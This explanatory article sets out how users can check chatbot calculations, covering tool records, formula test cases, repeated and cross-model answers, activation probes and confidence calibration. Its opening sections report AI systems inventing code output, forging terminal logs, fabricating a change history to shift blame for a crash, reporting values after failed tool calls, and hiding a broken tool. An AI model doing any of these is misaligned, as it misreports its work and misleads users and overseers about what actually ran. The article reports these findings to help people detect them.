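A program and a line of output in a reply don't prove that anything ran, because a language model can write both as ordinary text. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real chats, cites four in which the model presented invented output as the result of running code. Some users challenged fabrications like these, but others did not. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 53 cases in which coding assistants forged evidence such as terminal logs. In one, an assistant caused a crash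 and then invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame.

Better evidence comes from the chat application itself. When a tool runs, many applications add a label or a panel that opens to show what the model sent and what came back. The user should look at three things:

- **The tool record:** it should come from the application, outside the text of the reply.
- **The code:** its inputs should match the source, and its formula should match the one in the model's list.
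- **The output:** it should contain the figure that the reply gives.

If there is no such record, the user can paste the code into a free online Python page and run it. Asking the model to add two small numbers, as some people in the chat study did, doesn't show whether it has a working tool, because it would probably get the answer right without one.

Sometimes the software around the model contributes to a false claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs from 13 models. The share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. In 462 of 469 failed runs where a commercial model never got a tool result, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool, so the user got the model's prediction of the result.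 A different interface could change this behaviour considerably. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's own tool-calling format.

A genuine tool record is not quite enough either, because the tool may have returned nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) forced models to call a tool that always failed, in 1,024 test cases. In 14.1% of the replies, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or made up a reason for declining. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported "ok" and returned a missing, corrupted or outdated value.

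Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need a named way to report failure. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited provided one. A builder can make the tool return an explicit error whenever the result is empty or malformed, and tell the model to write "calculation failed" when it receives one. Users can add the same instruction to their own requests.

The newest models seem to make fewer false claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading statements, including false reports of completed actions and checks. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it about ten times as often. Users can't infer from these ratios how often to expect a false claim in an ordinary chat.

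OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on everyday prompts, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on some kinds of deception and worse on others. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reads the card's charts as showing a large drop in invented tool results but more overconfident answers.

### An exact answer to the wrong sum

A program's result is exact, but the model still has to turn the question into the right program. This one runs without any fault:

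```
odds = [1.50, 4.20, 7.00]
inverse = [1 / (1 + x) for x in odds]
print([round(i / sum(inverse), 3) for i in inverse])
```

The program prints 0.558, 0.268 and 0.174, the wrong football answer. The inputs match the betting slip, the tool record is genuine, and the output matches the reply. A user who types the same formula into a spreadsheet will get the same figures. Without the rounding, the program would give the home win as 0.5576407507, which is still wrong. The only mistake is the "1 +" in the second line, which is correct only for odds that exclude the stake.

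Word problems can remain difficult for a model even when it has a calculator. In the study by Wu and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B got practically all the plain multiplications right, but it got only 56% of the word problems right, despite using the calculator on 94% of them. A limit on the length of the models' replies may have lowered that score, but the word problems also required the model to work out what to calculate.

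A user can test a formula by running it on a case with a known answer. Imagine a wheel that is half red, a quarter blue and a quarter green, run by someone who takes no profit. A £1 bet should pay back £2 on red and £4 on blue or green, so the decimal odds are 2.00, 4.00 and 4.00. The program should return 50%, 25% and 25%, but the program above returns 45.5%, 27.3% and 27.3%. For this test, the user only needs to know that decimal odds state the total paid back.

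The test case needs unequal odds, because at odds of 2.00 on each side, as with a fair coin, the right and wrong formulas both give 50%.

Test cases are harder to invent for income tax or a pension allowance, where the answer depends on rules that a government can change every year. For these, the tax authority's calculator or published table of rates is a better check than any recomputation, because it supplies the rule as well as the arithmetic. The user still has to pick the right tax year and enter the right income. For a loan, the repayment table in the lender's agreement serves the same purpose.

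No official body sets the formula for converting odds, and many online calculators get the bookmaker's margin wrong. A spreadsheet such as Whelan's is safer because a user can see the formula in its cells.

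## Asking again, asking another model, and reading internal signals

A calculator can't show that a formula is wrong, so a user may hope that a second answer, from the same model or a different one, will expose the mistake. Some developers can also look for signs of an error inside the model.

### Asking the same question again

Chatbots usually write with some randomness, so the same question can produce different figures. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses this variation by collecting several replies and taking the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early success with PaLM-540B, an older Google model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model got 56.5% right with one worked answer per problem and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 answers.

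Voting can work even when a model is usually wrong. If 30% of its replies to a question are right and the other 70% are spread over dozens of different wrong answers, the right answer is the most common one. But if a single wrong answer appears in 40% of replies, it will win a large vote, and collecting more replies makes that more certain. A large vote then has almost no chance of being right, compared with 30% for a single reply.

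*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect in two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) reports that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other.

Whether asking again exposes a mistake depends on its cause. If a model drops a carry at random in 2% of its attempts at a sum, two separate replies will both contain that error about 0.04% of the time. If it wrongly uses the rule for odds that exclude the stake in 90% of its replies, two replies will share that mistake 81% of the time.

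Many current chatbots write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this makes their mistakes more repetitive. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off, collecting eight replies to each problem. The measure was the chance that two wrong replies to the same problem match:

collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong replies, and nₐ is the number that give one particular wrong answer. Suppose four replies about the football match are wrong, and three give 17.4% for the away win while one gives 17.9%. The result is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 0.5.

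Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the replies were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Users of a reasoning model can therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but a wrong answer is more likely to be repeated if they ask again.

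Agreement between replies can be a poor sign of accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 replies that students had collected by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. (This is not the Ding behind the World Cup benchmark.) When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Those questions had only four options, which makes agreement easier. On competition problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, agreement was a better guide, though still a weak one. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so the 48% is not an estimate for current chatbots.

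Asking three times takes a user a few minutes and triples a developer's bill. Each attempt needs a new conversation so the earlier answers don't influence it. If a question has one right answer, different figures are a clear warning of an error. Matching figures mostly rule out a random slip, but a calculator is a better check for that.

### Asking the model to check its own work

Many users type "Are you sure?" The model then has to find a mistake in a finished solution, which is a different task from solving the problem.

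In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models step-by-step solutions that each contained a mistake, presented them as a student's work, and asked for the first wrong step. The set included 1,002 solutions to school word problems and 2,077 to harder competition problems.

In some runs the prompt also included a correct solution. In others the model first used the correct solution to repair the faulty one, keeping the student's method, and then looked for the error with the repaired version for reference.

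| First wrong step found | School problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o, with the problem and the faulty solution | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o, with a correct solution as well | 63.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o, with a repaired version of the faulty solution | 64.6% | 49.4% |

A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the mistake in a wrong solution. Llama 3.1 405B can solve 96.8% of school problems like these, but it found the wrong step in only 49.9% of them when it had no correct solution for comparison.

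Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained for mathematics, fell from 45.0% to 30.4% on the school problems when it had the correct solution. When it tried to repair a solution, it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the right total.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were not checking their own answers. Every solution in the test contained a mistake, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would find fault with a correct one.

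A newer experiment did have a model judge its own work. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, write 12 solutions to each problem and then compared several ways of choosing among them.

| Way of choosing | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores its own solutions from 0 to 10 | 95.9% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
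| Majority vote over its own solutions | 96.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Agreement among four companies' models | 97.2% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice from the 12 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The model's own scores were the worst guide on all three tests. Ding found something similar in a test of 50 questions. Asking GPT-4.1-mini whether its answer was true gave a signal so weak that it could have been due to chance.

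A narrow question may work better than a general request to check. Claude Opus 5 reliably spotted the impossible designs in Yang and Wang's engineering test only when the researchers asked about nothing else. For the football match, a user could open a new conversation and ask, "Do decimal odds include the stake, and what formula follows from that?"

That takes no longer than typing "Are you sure?", which doesn't direct the model to any particular step. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems often fit their answers to a user's stated preferences, so a doubtful tone may also lead the model to abandon a right answer.

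### Asking a different model

Another company's model was trained differently, so it may make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions (0.05 × 0.05). Even then, their wrong answers may differ, which would show the user that at least one is wrong.

If the second model instead repeats the first one's wrong answer 30% of the time, the comparison misses errors on 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, of questions. In 1,000 questions, the first model makes 50 mistakes, and the comparison exposes 35 of them. If the second model also has a 5% error rate and answers those 35 questions correctly, it makes 35 errors on questions that the first got right. The user then sees 70 disagreements, and the first answer was correct in half of them.

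Measurements suggest that 30% is a reasonable figure. Liu calculated how strongly errors go together, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that the models always fail on the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated replies from one model, 0.52 for different sizes of Qwen and 0.47 for models from different companies. If both models have error rate e and correlation ρ, then:

P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e)

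At an error rate of 5%, this gives about 70% for asking the same model again and 50% for asking another company's model.

Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other, compared with the 33% and 13% expected by chance.

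Combining the 50% with these results gives a 21% to 30% chance of a repeated mistake. The estimate is rough because the numbers come from different tests and people usually ask chatbots for a figure rather than a choice from a list.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

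Shared mistakes seem especially common when a question depends on rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Tax and pension questions probably resemble these legal questions more than they resemble pure arithmetic.

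Agreement between models is stronger evidence of a correct answer in mathematics than in science. Liu gave the same problems to four models from different companies. All four agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. On the GPQA science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time.

All four models gave the same answer to six of the 198 science questions and were marked wrong. Two of the six were marking errors. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. In one of these, all four gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, where the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Several models could also make the same set-up error in a betting or tax question if they have learned the same inappropriate convention.

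Using different models can also take fewer replies than repeating one. On 30 hard competition problems, a vote over 32 replies from one model got 43.3% right, while four different models answering once each got 70.0%. Liu also tried asking two models first and the other two only when the first pair disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of all four models with an average of 2.2 replies per problem. A user can likewise open a third chatbot only when the first two disagree.

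### When the answers disagree

A disagreement is a reason to check, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the reference answers. One question was how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly.

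| Chatbot | Reply | Difference from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $53,892.27 | – |
| Grok 4 | $53,892.27 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $53,890.45 | $1.82 too low |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $53,906.50 | $14.23 too high |
| ChatGPT-5 | $53,908.65 | $16.38 too high |

Someone who asked only Claude and ChatGPT would have seen two figures about $2 apart and might have thought they confirmed each other, but both were off by more than that. The errors are small enough to ignore for most purposes, and a user who needs the exact figure can calculate it in a spreadsheet with =50000*(1+5%/52)^78. These chatbots date from October 2025, so their accuracy matters less here than how their answers compare.

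Some questions have no single right answer. In August 2025, three finance researchers asked the free versions of seven chatbots how much a family should keep in emergency savings. The family had two children, one earner making $100,000 a year, and no mortgage. Quartz (2026) reports that the recommendations ranged from $19,500 to $37,500.

Both figures could be reasonable. For example, $19,500 covers three months of spending at $6,500 a month, and $37,500 covers six months at $6,250. A user who asks each chatbot for its assumptions can see whether the figures differ because of the arithmetic or because of how cautious each plan is. Averaging the two figures would hide the reason they differ.

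The researchers also varied only the race and gender of the person in the question, which should not affect the sum, and some chatbots changed their recommendations. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, reports that the advice was still sound overall.

The chatbots agreed much more on how much a retiree should withdraw from savings each year. According to Peat, all seven recommended 4% for everyone, but Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some people. The 4% figure is a traditional rule of thumb, so agreement shows that the rule is widely known, not that it suits a particular retiree.

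When two chatbots disagree about a calculation, the user can ask both for their steps and find the first line that differs. If the inputs differ, the user can check them against the original document. If the formulas differ, the user needs a test case or an official source, because a third chatbot may make the same mistake as one of the first two.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and transforms them in a series of stages called layers. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict one fact from these numbers, such as the digit the model is about to write.

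In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. They read the model's activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, and focused on the hundreds digit, which was wrong in almost all the incorrect totals.

Researchers trained one probe to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit. One of their probe designs places the ten digits around a circle and converts the model's activations into an angle. For example, an angle of 216° stands for 6, because 216/360 × 10 = 6.

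In the later layers, both kinds of probe were right at least about 90% of the time on a test set that included sums the model got right and sums it got wrong. The model's activations therefore often contained information about the right digit even when the model wrote a different one. If the two probes disagree, the answer is probably wrong. The best detectors that compared the two probes, or used a single probe trained to recognise errors, classified more than 90% of the answers correctly.

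A probe might do this by learning to add the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues tested that possibility and found that probes could recover the original numbers almost perfectly from an early layer but could predict the total accurately only from later layers. This suggests that the probes depend on the model's own calculation. The researchers conclude that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the answer.

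The detectors also worked on word problems that needed only addition. They were 80–90% accurate when the model wrote each step in a fixed format. When it wrote the steps in ordinary prose, the best detector was 72% accurate.

Finding an error was much easier than fixing it. On the word problems, a detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. The model then redid each flagged step after a message such as "That step looks suspicious". With the best wording, it corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. With a more forceful message, which called the step "definitely wrong", it corrected only 16 and made one right step wrong.

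The accuracy figures come from test sets with far more errors than normal use would produce. Gemma got only 1.04% of the three-digit sums wrong. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. In 10,000 sums, it would catch 94 of the 104 errors but also flag about 990 right answers, so only about one warning in twelve would be correct. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

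Ordinary users can't run this check because chat applications don't show a model's activations. A builder needs direct access to the model, which usually means running an open one. Training a probe took at most an hour on one graphics card in this study. But training also requires many examples with known answers, and generating the model's replies to the word problems took 90 hours of computing.

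Even for builders, sending additions to a calculator is simpler and more accurate. These probes also can't detect a wrong formula, because a correct calculation with the wrong formula contains no arithmetic error. Probes would be more valuable if they could recognise a bad set-up, but this experiment didn't test that.

The largest model in the study was Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, and its detectors also passed 90% on simple sums. Althoubi tested more kinds of signals, including a probe and the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Althoubi's problems covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the results are not directly comparable.

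In 280 comparisons, giving more weight to replies with stronger signals never did significantly better than a plain majority vote. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on. A builder would therefore have to test such a signal again after changing how the model runs.

### With time for only one check

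If the user knows the right formula, a calculator is still the best single check. Otherwise, the most useful of the checks above is to ask a model from a different company. The user should give it the original question without the first answer, and ask for the formula as well as the result. This takes a minute or two and can expose a set-up error that the first model would repeat.

A user can reasonably rely on a figure when the answers match and little is at stake. For a tax limit or a pension rule, several models may share the same mistake, so checking the official source is a better use of the user's time than asking again or asking another model.

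If the second model gives the home win a probability of 63.6% instead of 55.8%, the formulas will show that one reply added 1 to the odds and the other didn't. The user can then test both formulas on the coloured wheel described earlier.

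## Judging what the model's stated confidence is worth

A user can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. If it replies, "The home win has a 55.8% chance, and I am 95% confident in that figure," the 55.8% is about the match and the 95% is about the conversion. The 95% helps only if answers with high stated confidence are right more often than other answers, and nobody can judge that from one reply.

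### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right.

- Model A says 80% every time. It is perfectly calibrated and no help in finding its 20 errors.
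- Model B says 95% for 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and a user who checks only the 20 doubtful answers will find 16 of the 20 errors.
- Model C says 99% for every right answer and 91% for every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a user who had noticed the pattern could find every error.

| Model | Expected calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
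|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| B | 0 | 0.875 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.174 | 1 | 0.166 |

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, usually ten, and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

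All of model C's answers fall in the top confidence band. Their average confidence is 97.4% and 80% are right, so the calibration error is 0.174. Using twenty narrower bands for the same answers would raise the error to 0.190, so two studies' figures are comparable only if they used the same bands.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

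The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.95², or 0.9025, at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Lower confidence increases the penalty for a right answer, from 0.0025 at 95% to 0.16 at 60%.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so models A and C get nearly the same score for opposite reasons. It also depends on accuracy. A model that answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly and always states *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*). A model has to beat that score before a user can learn anything about individual answers from its confidence.

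### Why honest probabilities score best

Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in 1950. Its main attraction is that forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected cost is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 95% receives 0.2725. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if its average penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

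Many natural alternatives to the squared penalty don't make honesty a forecaster's best strategy. If the penalty were the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Forecasters would then do best by claiming certainty whenever they thought rain was more likely than not.

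A good scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but they also need feedback to become calibrated. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 65% of the time can discover this by keeping records, then lower future forecasts. This takes many resolved questions. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten 80% forecasts will come true. With 100 such forecasts, there is almost no chance that 60 or fewer will.

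People constantly find out whether sports and weather predictions were right. But someone who asks a chatbot ten questions about tax in a year, and learns the right answer to two of them, can't work out how often the chatbot is right when it says it's "90% sure".

### Forecasting football matches

Football forecasts allow a direct comparison between language models and the betting market. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) recorded forecasts by seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before each match began. They varied the time of the forecast, the order of the questions and whether the model could search the web, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

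Their Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all three results, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecast that gives each result the same chance scores 0.667. The correct conversion in the football example (63.6%, 22.7% and 13.6%) would score 0.20 after a home win and 1.20 after an away win.

With web search, and about two hours before kick-off, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.497, which ties the 0.498 average of the bookmakers' final odds with the margin removed. This is impressive because betting odds are hard to beat. But Gemini was the best of seven models, and it may have benefited from betting odds it found online. Schröder and colleagues did not supply odds, but models with web search mentioned markets or odds in their reasons 60 percentage points more often than models without it.

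Web search improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512 in forecasts made a day ahead. The choice of model made less difference, and none of the 21 comparisons between pairs of models was statistically significant.

The models also rated their confidence in each forecast. In the group of forecasts with the lowest ratings, the average Brier score was 0.620 and the result forecast as most likely came true 49.8% of the time. In the group with the highest ratings, the figures were 0.423 and 73.1%. Confidence was therefore informative, probably in part because some matches are much more one-sided than others.

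None of this shows that a model can tell when its own sum is wrong. Uncertainty about a match comes from the world, and a model can estimate it from how often strong teams beat weak ones. Those results don't help it estimate the chance of an error in its own working, such as a slip at one carry or the use of a formula that doesn't fit the odds.

Forecasting scores are also a poor way to detect a calculation error. If the right conversion gives the true chances in the football example, it would score 0.525 on average, and the wrong reply (55.8%, 26.8% and 17.4%) would score 0.534. Even if a model made that mistake in every match of a World Cup, the effect on its score would probably be too small to distinguish from luck. Multiplying each probability by its odds reveals the mistake in a single match.

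### How well models rate their own answers

In the more relevant tests, a model answers a question whose correct answer is known and then estimates how likely its own answer is to be right. The results look contradictory at first.

One of the more favourable tests is *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. A quarter of the questions were precise calculations. One was to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round to the nearest whole number. The answer is 85, but someone who rounds √867 to 29.445 will take the digit to be 5 instead of 4 and get 107. The other questions were about moving objects, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

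The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the score each model would have had if its stated confidence had always equaled its overall accuracy.

| | Right answers | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
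| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models' confidence ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were no better than giving every answer the same rating, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than that. Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

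ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always saying 25%. That sounds more damning than it is. A model that is right 69% of the time and says so every time also scores worse than 0.1875, because its results are harder to predict than a random guesser's failures. Judged against constant confidence, only Flash-Lite did clearly badly. The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it says little about people in general.

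*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. Across 11 models and six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The size and direction of the gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions.

To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also estimated the chance that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from official US life tables. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Confidence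 rose with the wider range, but by less than the real chance did. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task. The correlation between their confidence and the real chance was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. They also gave finer estimates, with 61.1% of their ratings being multiples of 5%, compared with 91.4% for the others.

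### Confidence that adds up to 300%

If exactly one of four options is right, a model's stated confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models. They presented each option in turn as the answer the model had just given, and asked the model how confident it was. The totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked.

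When the researchers then presented the same options as the user's answers, the totals fell to between 135% and 243%, which is still too high but clearly better. On school maths problems, the models were on average between 10 and 20 percentage points more confident when an answer appeared to be their own. The effect varied widely, and was below one point for one model when it gave its confidence as a percentage. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed the same bias on general-knowledge questions.

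Models are overconfident partly because of the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 15.8 percentage points higher in the finished chat models than in the raw versions, even though the chat models answered more questions correctly. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings (RLHF) may be one reason, if the raters prefer confident replies.

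A user can apply the finding by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking, "How likely is it that this answer is correct, from 0 to 100%?" The wording should not suggest that a chatbot wrote it. Asking this way tends to lower the model's confidence, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not show that it makes wrong answers easier to pick out.

### Wrong answers at 80% confidence or more

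In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit, Sánchez had six leading models answer 41 questions about finance and insurance, three times each, by searching a folder of invented documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence rating. Of these, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or higher, and only 9% were rated below 50.

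The 72% figure depends on the marking program, which rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under a provisional rescoring, the figure fell to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that confident wrong answers are common under every scoring, but that their exact share is uncertain.

Each percentage is the share of wrong answers that were confident, but a user looking at a confident answer needs to know the share of confident answers that were wrong. With the original scoring, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 107 answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more in the cluttered folder, and 18 of them (17%) were wrong. Those 18 made up 78% of the 23 wrong answers that it rated. High confidence was therefore fairly good evidence that an answer was right, but a user who checked only the answers rated below 80 would have missed most of the errors.

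The models also used the confidence scale differently. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. A user could hardly use those ratings to choose which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 rated 97 of its answers at 90 or above. Those ratings averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of the 97 answers were right.

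### Reconciling the results

Difficulty explains much of the disagreement. If a model's confidence stays near 85% whatever the question, it will look underconfident on a test where it gets 95% right and overconfident on one where it gets 60% right. Claude Fable 5 has been both. In the cluttered folder, it gave numerical confidence ratings for 118 answers, averaging 88%, and got 81% of them right. Lee (2026) asked it to match three exam answers to their writers in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, and it was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%.

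A model can have useful discrimination and poor calibration, so depending on the measure, one study may report that confidence identifies the better answers while another reports that models are greatly overconfident. Users can therefore rely on ratings more for comparing two answers from the same model than for concluding that an answer rated 90% has a 10% chance of being wrong. Ratings from different models are hard to compare because a 90 from GPT-5.6 Sol and a 90 from Claude Fable 5 mean different things.

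### Arithmetic and factual questions

Few studies separate calculation from recall. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that nearly all the models they tested were accurate and well calibrated on precise calculations. This is encouraging, but high accuracy also makes good calibration easier, because a model that gets almost everything right can be well calibrated by giving 95% confidence every time.

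In *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their confidence before and after answering 750 trivia questions and 500 maths questions from an online forum. The table shows the ratings they gave afterwards.

| | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.194 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.315 | 0.751 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.077 | 0.703 |
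| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.108 | 0.791 |

Both models were worse calibrated on maths but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although Claude's differences are small enough to be due to chance. The better separation may come from having worked steps to judge, which a model lacks when it half-remembers a fact.

Ratings taken before and after answering give some support for asking a model for its confidence after it answers. Claude's AUC on maths was 0.500 before it tried the problem, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. But working through a problem doesn't always help. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 before answering to 0.472 afterwards.

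These were difficult maths questions, and none of these studies measured confidence on plain addition or on converting odds. This gap hardly matters for plain addition, because a user can check the sum with a calculator. Set-up errors are the bigger concern. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes errors that a model makes while uncertain from "honest mistakes", in which it is confident and wrong. Even ratings that accurately report the model's confidence can't reveal these mistakes. If a model would convert the football odds with the same wrong formula nearly every time, its confidence in 55.8% is likely to be high.

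### The price of filtering by confidence

A developer could hide every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold. How many correct answers this also hides depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC (a measure of discrimination) of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

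In 1,000 questions, this model gives 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. The filter discards 390 of the right answers and keeps 360. The published figures fit best if the 5% is a share of all 1,000 questions, in which case 50 wrong answers also get through. Users would then see 410 answers, about 12% of them wrong.

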